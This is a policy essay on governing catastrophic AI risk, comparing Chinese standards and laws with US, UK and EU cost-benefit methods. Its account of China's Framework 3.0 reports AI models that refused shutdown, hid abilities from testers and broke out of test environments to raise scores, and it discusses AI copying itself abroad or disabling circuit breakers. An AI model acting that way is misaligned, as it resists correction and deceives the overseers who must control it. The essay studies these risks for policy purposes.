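Chinese officials call their approach to extreme dangers "bottom-line thinking", where the bottom line is a limit that must hold whatever happens. Xi Jinping, the Party leader, has long told officials to prepare for the worst while working for the best.

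*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) applied the idea to AI. Weng, then a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asked readers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng argued that researchers treat AI as an ordinary social risk, watching processes and outcomes but neglecting who creates the danger and how it affects later generations. The proposed remedies included safety thresholds, designs that assume the worst case, and spare capacity so that one failure does not bring down everything else.

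British emergency planners take a similar approach when they write a reasonable worst-case scenario. Like Weng, they can begin without an agreed probability, but someone still has to set the threshold. A threshold such as "no model may help a novice make a pathogen" is easy to support in principle, but people will disagree about how much help counts.

Officials are supposed to be "inclusive and prudent" toward new technologies that do not cross the line. Under the State Council's 2019 regulations on the business environment, which gave the phrase a legal meaning, regulators should leave new technologies room to develop while ensuring quality and safety, and may neither simply ban them nor leave them unregulated.

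*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is the latest edition of the country's main guidance on AI risk. It recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under supervision, with room to make mistakes and correct them. It also calls for timely action against risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development.

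This approach works well for a customer-service agent that gives wrong refunds, because the company can correct the agent and pay the customers. It works much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, so even the first mistake may be impossible to undo.

### How a warning becomes a standard

Chinese officials may hear warnings of AI catastrophe from scientists, companies or CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Such warnings have more influence when Party leaders adopt them as a priority. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, that AI posed unprecedented risks, and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

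Party leaders then put their priorities into five-year plans. In the proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan, they repeated the standing instruction to coordinate development and security. According to the industry report *网络安全 2026* (2026), they also made "preventing and defusing" risks the main theme of security policy for the period. That theme covers risks ranging from bank failures to floods, so ministries can work on AI catastrophe under the plan, but it doesn't specify how much effort they should spend on it.

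The State Council and its ministries turn priorities into programmes and rules. The CAC leads on AI content and security, while the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, is responsible for growth. The CAC relies on TC260 for technical detail. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when the framework's second edition came out in 2025, described the CAC as not rushing to issue new binding rules and as keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

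State banks, research centres under several ministries, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped to write TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to using AI securely. The companies know their own models best, but they are helping to write the standards by which regulators will judge them. Carey made a similar complaint about the EU's Code of Practice.

The wording of Xi's 2025 instruction changed little in this process. In Framework 3.0, TC260 recommends building systems of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It also promises answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These appear to be the questions about coexistence, security, ethics and inclusiveness that open Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a report on the July conference at which Xi spoke. TC260 published the framework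 two months after the conference.

TC260's publications can gain legal force in steps. Companies may ignore a recommended national standard unless a law or regulator relies on it, but they must obey a mandatory one. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect guidance to become binding much faster in China than in the United States. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards it would need four months after the first edition of the framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year.

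### What the 2019 decision-making rules require

The State Council's Interim Regulations on Procedures for Major Administrative Decisions, which took effect in September 2019, set general rules for how officials in China should reach important decisions. Local governments, from counties up to provinces, must follow them when adopting major policies, plans or public construction projects. The rules exclude government lawmaking, macroeconomic policy and emergency response, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not have to follow them when it writes an AI regulation.

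Suppose a city wants AI agents to run its water network. Because the plan is technical, the responsible department must have experts review whether it is necessary, feasible and scientifically sound. If the plan could harm public safety or social stability, it also needs a risk assessment. Lawyers check that it is legal, and the city's leaders discuss it together before the mayor decides.

The department analyses costs and benefits only "as needed", so officials may produce something like a British impact assessment but don't have to, and they never have to show that benefits exceed costs. The leaders may go ahead if the risk assessment shows that the danger is controllable. Otherwise, they must change the plan until it is. This procedure applies bottom-line thinking, and a plan could pass even if it wasted a great deal of money.

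Officials can also face lifelong accountability for a decision that breaks the rules and goes badly wrong, or for delaying one that the law required them to make promptly, if serious losses follow. American and British officials rarely face such personal consequences for delay.

The assessment is poorly suited to the million-death warning, though, because it examines the dangers of government proposals. A private company's next model would not trigger it, however alarming the model's test results.

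### Three editions of the framework

TC260 released the framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. All three editions are guidance, and commentators describe each as non-binding (the lawyer Mark, 2024, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, on the first; Sheehan and Singer on the second; Wen on the third). Wen adds that regulators may judge companies against the third edition, so ignoring it completely would be risky.

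The largest changes relevant to catastrophe came between TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) and version 2.0 a year later.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Training data may contain weapons knowledge, and search tools attached to a model may help extremists find more |
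| Loss of control | A future "ethical" risk: AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people | People keep final authority at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations |
| Risk grading | Grade AI systems, and register those above an unspecified capability threshold | Five levels of risk, judged by intelligence, use and scale |

Version 2.0 changed less on weapons than some accounts suggest. Sheehan and Singer mention excluding sensitive weapons data from training as one of the countermeasures proposed in 2.0, but TC260 had already recommended this in version 1.0, along with tracing how customers use AI systems. In 2.0, TC260 explained more clearly how the harm would happen. It warned that extremists might use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons (quoted in China Daily, 2025), a sequence officials could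 test step by step.

The treatment of loss of control changed more. Version 1.0 put it last in a list of risks that began with discrimination, and the countermeasures for that list were filtering data for bias and having emergency controls in important sectors. Neither would do much about an AI system that copied itself to computers abroad. A circuit breaker at least addresses the right problem, but it works only if the system cannot disable it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology quoted by Sheehan and Singer, thought that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

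The meaning of "loss of control" is still unsettled. TC260 also used the term in 2.0 for the spread of weapons knowledge, where the AI may be doing what its user wants. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), compiled by researchers at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It separates a machine that stops following its rules from people who lose command of it. A regulator would need that distinction to write a test, because an agent can break a rule while its operator can still switch it off.

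SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". They help officials match safeguards to dangers without estimating a probability. But scale is a poor guide to catastrophe, since a tool that designs viruses may have thirty users while a chatbot has 100 million. If a regulator gave scale the same weight as the other two factors, the virus tool could receive a lower grade than it deserves. TC260 left the details to a later standard and to each sector's regulators.

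TC260's Framework 3.0 goes further on loss of control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that it may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also calls for research into agreed guidelines for "catastrophic risks".

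Officials admit that they cannot yet test for much of this. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said regular professional testing is still missing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. For now, officials may have no better evidence that a model is safe than the company's own claim.

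### What companies must do by law

The binding rules look rather different from the frameworks. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". In practice this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. The measures do not apply to companies that only do research or use a model internally.

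Chinese law selects services for scrutiny by their possible influence on the public, whereas the EU selects models by the computing power used to train them. Developers in China must file with regulators for a small chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people, but not for a far more capable model that never leaves their laboratory, even if that model is more likely to escape control.

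The provider tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to Beijing. Regulators may also run their own tests. TC260's technical requirements of February 2024, which a recommended national standard has since replaced, listed 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism and terrorism. The others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and commercial misconduct.

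Under those requirements, a provider put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, so in a sample of 300 it could answer 15 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or political rumours, but not for instructions on making a pathogen more contagious.

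TC260 did mention catastrophe in the same document. It told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or pass mark to that advice.

Four other measures, one still in preparation, fill in the picture.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it mostly addresses |
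|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Binding since September 2025 | Deception and rumours |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding since January 2026 | Cyberattacks, data leaks and failures of critical systems |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | Binding since July 2026 | Companion chatbots and their effects on users |
| Mandatory standard on the security of AI agents | Approved for drafting in July 2026 | Agents' security |

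The amended Cybersecurity Law comes closest to addressing catastrophe. Lawmakers added an article under which the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is addressed to the government and gives developers no new duty to test whether their systems could help create weapons or escape human control. The heavier penalties elsewhere in the law have more effect. An operator that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if critical infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. If AI agents attacked a power grid, the operator whose defences failed could face such a fine, but only after the grid had gone down.

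The rules on human-like services came into force in mid-July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial cybersecurity. The CAC's December 2025 draft concentrated on emotional dependence, children, and users at risk of suicide. These harms are serious, but far smaller in scale than a catastrophe that kills a million people.

Police enforcement also suggests a focus on content. In June 2026 police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of people using AI to spread rumours, and the Ministry of Public Security announced a punishment for generating a fake police interview to attract customers, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Police choose which cases to publicise and would have good reason to keep quiet about one involving pathogens, so the public record may exaggerate how much of their work concerns content. China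 has other laws against making biological weapons, but they punish the attacker and do not specify what an AI developer must do before an attack.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies could export restricted technologies if they complied with the licensing rules.

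The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but exempts access through an application programming interface, the usual way for one company's software to use another's model. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A separate rule requiring advance registration took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

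Officials named preventing misuse as one aim. They also described the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Given the exemptions, preventing misuse is unlikely to be the main purpose. A terrorist abroad who wanted help with a pathogen could still query a Chinese model over the internet or download an open-weight one. The controls would be much more effective at keeping foreigners from obtaining sensitive state data and valuable designs, and the Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times explain them this way.

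The catalogue could still be used for safety. If tests showed that a model gave dangerous help with biology, ministers could add that class of model to the banned list before anyone agreed on how likely an attack was. The US government used its export powers in a similar way against two Anthropic models in June 2026. It went further than the Chinese draft would, because it cut off foreigners' access as well as technology transfers.

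### A governing concern, or a secondary one?

Some observers now think that China's leaders treat catastrophic risk as a problem to govern, and guidance from the standards committee TC260 supports this view. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and by 2026 it had added threats to human survival. Concern has also spread beyond the committee. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, the Tsinghua scholars Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that terrorists and criminal networks could use frontier models to endanger international peace. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe.

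Sceptics reply that growth and political control still come first, and they can quote Framework 3.0 itself. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" just before it turns to catastrophic risks. Its list of AI's security risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. An official could therefore present faster domestic chip production as a contribution to AI safety.

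The government has set clearer goals for growth than for safety. The State Council's "AI+" programme sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. There is no comparable target for the share of frontier models that must pass a test for weapons knowledge. At a press conference in July 2026, according to the digest's issue for the last week of that month, the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, listed more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models among the year's achievements, though people worried about misuse would consider those downloads a danger.

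The sceptics have the better case on binding law. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that control of politically sensitive content had been the main reason for its binding AI rules. Beijing's rhetoric has since moved towards concern about risk, but most of the binding duties have not changed.

But political control can also support safety. Sheehan and Singer point out that a party that insists on controlling information has strong reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. The filing system was built to police speech, but it also means the CAC has staff and test procedures and routinely checks models before the public can use them. British ministers have no such system for frontier models. China could add a serious biological test to its filing system with a technical standard and an instruction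 from above. Parliament or Congress would have to do much more to require one. Chinese officials may see no hurry, though. They "largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The mandatory standard for agents will be better evidence of how China weighs catastrophic risk than another edition of the framework, because companies will have to obey it. If the drafters require developers to prove that an agent cannot disable its own off switch, China will have a binding duty that directly addresses loss of control. They could instead require only passwords, access permissions and activity logs, which would make agents more secure but would not show whether anyone could stop one that had escaped. Jiang also promised faster work on a general AI law, with a "dynamic balance" between development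 and security, but gave no date.

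## Can a harm be weighed without an agreed probability?

Suppose an American agency proposes a rule on frontier models that would cost $1 billion a year, to prevent a catastrophe that would kill one million Americans. If the agency values each life at $13 million, the deaths would represent a loss of $13 trillion, so the rule's benefits would equal its cost if it cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 13,000.

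The latest official values of a statistical life are a little higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million, which makes the loss $14.2 trillion and the break-even cut 1 in 14,200. Other departments can use different values, because the 2003 Circular A-4 doesn't recommend one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. For health rules, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

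Few rules remove a danger completely. If this one removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth its cost only if the yearly probability is at least 1 in 1,420. That threshold would be 1 in 660 with the low health value and 1 in 2,150 with the high one.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Expected deaths avoided each year | Value of the benefit | Result at a cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $14.2 million | Fails |
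| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $142 million | Fails |
| 1 in 1,420 | 70 | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1.42 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $14.2 billion | Passes |

The benefit is a thousand times larger in the bottom row than in the top row, but it varies by little more than a factor of three across the whole range of health values. Experts' estimates of the probability could differ tenfold and still give the agency a clear answer, as long as they were all above or all below 1 in 1,420.

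The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 2,400 a year for slow progress and 1 in 470 for rapid progress, so the risk would meet the rule's threshold only if progress is rapid.

But that comparison undercounts the deaths. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population everywhere would kill about 34 million Americans. The rule would break even at a yearly probability of 1 in 48,000, so it would pass in both futures. For catastrophes this large, the assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk becomes harder to defend. Saeri and colleagues' experts expected all reasonable efforts together to cut the main risks by a little over 40%, so a tenth is a lot to expect from one rule.

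The required probability also depends on where the victims live. If the million deaths were spread across the world, an agency that counted only the roughly 41,000 American deaths would need a yearly probability of 1 in 58.

### The same rule in Britain

Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so a comparable catastrophe would kill 200,000. Suppose the British version of the rule costs £100 million a year. HM Treasury refers officials to the UK government's *TAG data book*, a workbook for transport appraisals, for the value of a prevented fatality. A transport minister gave that value as £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002), and it is now a little over £2 million. At £2 million per death, the loss would be £400 billion. The rule would then break even if it cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 4,000. If the rule removed a tenth of the risk, the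 yearly probability would have to be at least 1 in 400 for the rule to break even.

A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would therefore justify the rule in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The British rule costs less per resident, but it falls short because British officials put a lower price on a death. It would bring £40 million of priced benefits a year, so the gain in national security would have to be worth another £60 million (the switching value) for the rule to break even.

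Moore and Bateman note in a summary of British policy on risks to life that the value is meant to price small changes in risk. Officials would at least be using it for that purpose, since removing a tenth of a 1-in-400 danger would cut each resident's yearly risk of dying by about 1 in 1.4 million.

### A catastrophe thirty years away

Discounting changes the result if people pay for the rule now and the catastrophe would come much later. The table shows what harm in year 30 is worth today, and how much a single payment of $1 billion would have to reduce the risk of a million American deaths in that year to justify the cost.

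| Discount rate | Value today of $1 of harm in year 30 | Break-even cut in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (US) | $0.13 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 3% (US) | $0.41 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1.5% (UK rate for life and health) | $0.64 | 1 in 9,100 |

An American agency that discounted at 7% would need about five times the risk reduction required at the British health rate to justify the same spending. The real gap is smaller because US health officials assume that the value of a statistical life rises with earnings, by 1.117% a year on Kearsley's figures. Over 30 years that growth adds 40%, which raises the present value of a dollar of benefit from 13 cents to 18 at a 7% discount rate, and from 41 cents to 57 at 3%.

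Britain's low discount rate makes little difference if officials stop counting after the usual ten years, because they then leave out a catastrophe in year 30. If a rule reduced the yearly risk by the same amount for 30 years, the first ten years would account for only 38% of the discounted benefit.

### What officials would ask in Brussels and Beijing

An EU lawyer would first ask whether science supports the pathway by which the model would cause the deaths. If it does, the EU could act at any of the probabilities in the American table, and the lawyer would then ask whether the rule is proportionate.

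The probability could matter again at that stage. If it were 1 in 100,000, a developer could object to paying its share of a billion a year to avoid one expected death. That would be a good argument to make to legislators, but a weaker one in court, where judges give lawmakers wide latitude.

Chinese regulators do not appear to publish such calculations for AI. A Chinese official could grade the system under TC260's framework without putting a monetary value on the deaths.

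### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their premise is that a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so without relying on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A forecaster therefore needs some way to convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound.

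An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Kapoor and Narayanan think none of these comparisons helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out what size of impact would make agriculture collapse worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

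That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

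A government would struggle to judge from track records which forecaster of rare events to trust. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. The probabilities that matter for the American rule are lower, around 1 in 1,000, and with that as the floor their formula gives about a trillion forecasts.

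This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. In a tournament of 3,000 unrelated rare events, a forecaster who gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance would expect about three to happen. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, probably none would, and the exaggeration would be fairly obvious. So forecasters' handling of rare events can be tested more easily than the thought experiment suggests. But someone who is good at predicting dam failures may still be bad at predicting AI, and no tournament of this kind would show whether they are.

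Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The scoring also encourages high estimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so guessing high is safer for an unsure forecaster.

Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve this if they share the same biases, and the choice of average can decide the result. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Their ordinary mean is 1 in 360, and the American rule passes with $3.9 billion of benefits. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200, and the rule fails with less than $450 million. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when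 estimates differ this widely. The ordinary mean still gives the correct expected value if each expert is equally likely to be right, but nine-tenths of it comes from the most worried expert, whose judgement an agency would have to defend.

The objection weakens the American method most, because that method needs a number for any expensive rule, and it matters much less to the European method, where laboratory evidence about a pathway can be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath their essay that people who find the risk so uncertain can hardly be confident that restrictions would increase it.

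They would prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That is a demanding test for the American rule, because its other effects, such as preventing fraud, would have to be worth $1 billion a year, the value of saving 70 statistical lives. Pandemic defences can pass it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is then worth $32 billion a year, and they reckon that the defences they recommend would cost less. This argument is based on the historical rate of such pandemics, about one a century, and does not depend on a forecast about AI.

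### How much would ordinary economics spend?

Opponents of regulation sometimes claim that cost-benefit analysis supports their position. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues that AI's benefits are certain, whereas "there is no consensus that we face existential risks from AI." In the American example, that amounts to setting the probability at zero because experts disagree, even though none of the four imaginary experts put it at zero.

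Shulman and Thornley use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these risks come to about 1.85% per decade. That would make an American about ten times as likely to die in such a catastrophe as in a car accident.

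They then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at only $7 million, assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and discount it at 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

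Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their calculation. If every possible future life counted, a government could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny cut in the risk, and voters would not accept that. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar complaint, comparing such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Shulman and Thornley's argument avoids this problem because it counts a finite number of living Americans and puts a finite price on each life.

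But the paper shows less about AI than about biology. By its estimate, AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the money, and most of the rest would go on pandemic defences. The American rule would also cost $10 billion over ten years. To justify that cost on the paper's cautious assumptions, the rule would have to cut the chance of a five-billion-death catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. That sounds easy, and the paper notes that the risk estimates need not be accurate as long as the risks exceed some low value. But its case for the 0.1-point reduction is thin. It relies on readers imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

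The economist Charles Jones builds a model of how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a death risk of roughly 0.3%. In his model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

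s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying them by the value of remaining life gives 1.8%.

In the full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade under the baseline assumptions. Halving the extinction risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers it to 8.3%, and a baseline risk of 0.1% lowers it to zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of them. He drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only one simulation in twenty began with a risk below 0.1%. Someone who was unsure of the risk's order of magnitude would have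 given small risks much more weight, and the best amount would have been zero more often.

The baseline answer in the March 2025 version is also hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output. It lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or 0.4 years of output. The model appears to weigh ten years of spending against the value of life as if the spending cost only one year's income. Jones's simpler argument does not have this problem. At $10 million a life, people would pay $100,000 each to remove a 1% risk entirely, which is roughly 6% of output a year for 20 years, but it is hard to find spending that would remove the risk.

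*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also assumes that spending to prevent catastrophe would work. It finds that a planner acting for the whole of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to guarantee a good outcome, even if the risk were as low as 1%. If development could be stopped, the planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%.

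Economists' assumptions about how much risk a measure would remove differ at least as much as forecasters' probabilities. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of the total risk. At that rate, the $10 billion that the American rule costs over a decade would remove about 0.01% of the risk, rather than a tenth. For a catastrophe that killed every American, the rule would break even at a yearly probability of 1 in 483,000 if it removed a tenth of the risk, but about 1 in 560 at Jones's rate. An agency could collect more forecasts of extinction without narrowing that gap, because the forecasters were not asked what a particular rule would do.

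### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the expected loss from a catastrophe as P(E) × E[L | E], the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If the event is defined as at least a million deaths, the worst cases can pull that average well above a million. Suppose the yearly chance of at least one million American deaths is 1 in 1,000, of at least ten million is 1 in 10,000, and so on up to the whole population. The expected toll is then about 6,800 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 if every catastrophe killed exactly a million. With this higher average loss, the American rule would break even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 9,700 instead of 1 in 1,420.

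Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman used fat tails to show that a standard cost-benefit analysis of climate change could break down, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's premise about evidence was that scientists have only limited data on how a system behaves under extreme conditions. They must therefore allow for the possibility that outcomes vary more than the data suggest, which fattens the tail. His premise about values was that an extra unit of consumption becomes worth more and more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. In simplified form, the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future is proportional to

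∫ e^(ηy) f(y) dy

Here y measures how far consumption falls, on a logarithmic scale, f(y) is the probability density of a fall that large, and η measures how quickly extra consumption gains value as people get poorer. The exponential term grows very fast, but if f(y) is a bell curve, it shrinks even faster and the total stays finite. If f(y) has a fat tail, it shrinks only as a power of y, so the total is infinite and people should apparently give up almost everything to guard against the worst case.

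Weitzman said that analysts have to cap the loss somewhere, for instance by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, and that their answer may depend heavily on the cap they choose.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and having nothing to consume is treated as infinitely bad. People do not behave as if having nothing were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death for money or convenience every day. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against asteroids and many other remote dangers. Nordhaus added that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

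Nordhaus is right that the expected loss isn't infinite, at least in the American example, because the price per life and the size of the population cap it at about $4.8 quadrillion. OMB's 2023 formula for risk aversion has the flaw he criticised, since it breaks down close to total ruin. His point about changing course is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because people might have very little time to act after losing control. Part of Weitzman's argument also still holds. Even with the cap, the fat tail made the expected toll nearly seven times larger, and the size of that increase depends on the catastrophes experts know least about.

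### Choosing the least bad worst case

An official could decide without using probabilities by following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The third option below is a hypothetical measure that removes the danger completely.

| Option | Yearly cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | One million deaths |
| Rule that removes a tenth of the risk | $1 billion | One million deaths, and $1 billion spent |
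| Measure that removes all of the risk | $500 billion | $500 billion spent |

Under maximin, the official must reject the $1 billion rule because the catastrophe could still happen, and the rule's cost would make that worst case slightly worse. The official must choose the $500 billion measure, however unlikely the catastrophe is. On an expected-value calculation, that measure is worth its cost only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 28. At 1 in 1,000, the country would be spending $500 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $14.2 billion.

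The choice also depends on which outcomes the official thinks to list. If the rule banned a model that would have helped doctors stop a natural pandemic, its worst case might be two million deaths, and maximin would then favour having no rule.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, considered the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst case, in the article *Maximin* (2020). Sunstein thinks it is generally a terrible way to regulate, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be and what people lose by preventing it. He makes an exception for deep uncertainty when the worst case is catastrophic. Even then, he is wary if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up enormous benefits. Frontier AI might well qualify for the exception, but it also raises both worries, since developers promise cures and rapid growth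 from the same models.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* attributes a more modest position to Sunstein, that regulators facing a catastrophic risk should choose the cheapest way of achieving their aim. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a UN statement of environmental principles, similarly refers to "cost-effective measures". Without an agreed probability, an official can still choose the $1 billion rule over a $3 billion rule that removes the same tenth of the risk. But this comparison does not show whether either rule is worth having. Someone must first decide how much of the risk to remove, and in the EU and China that decision is openly political.

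## Should rules wait for better evidence?

An official who cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe this year may be able to next year. Whether to wait depends on which consequences are irreversible, and with frontier AI both regulating and waiting can have them. Developers required to build secure laboratories can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But if a government waits and the danger is real, it can't take back the model weights that developers published in the meantime.

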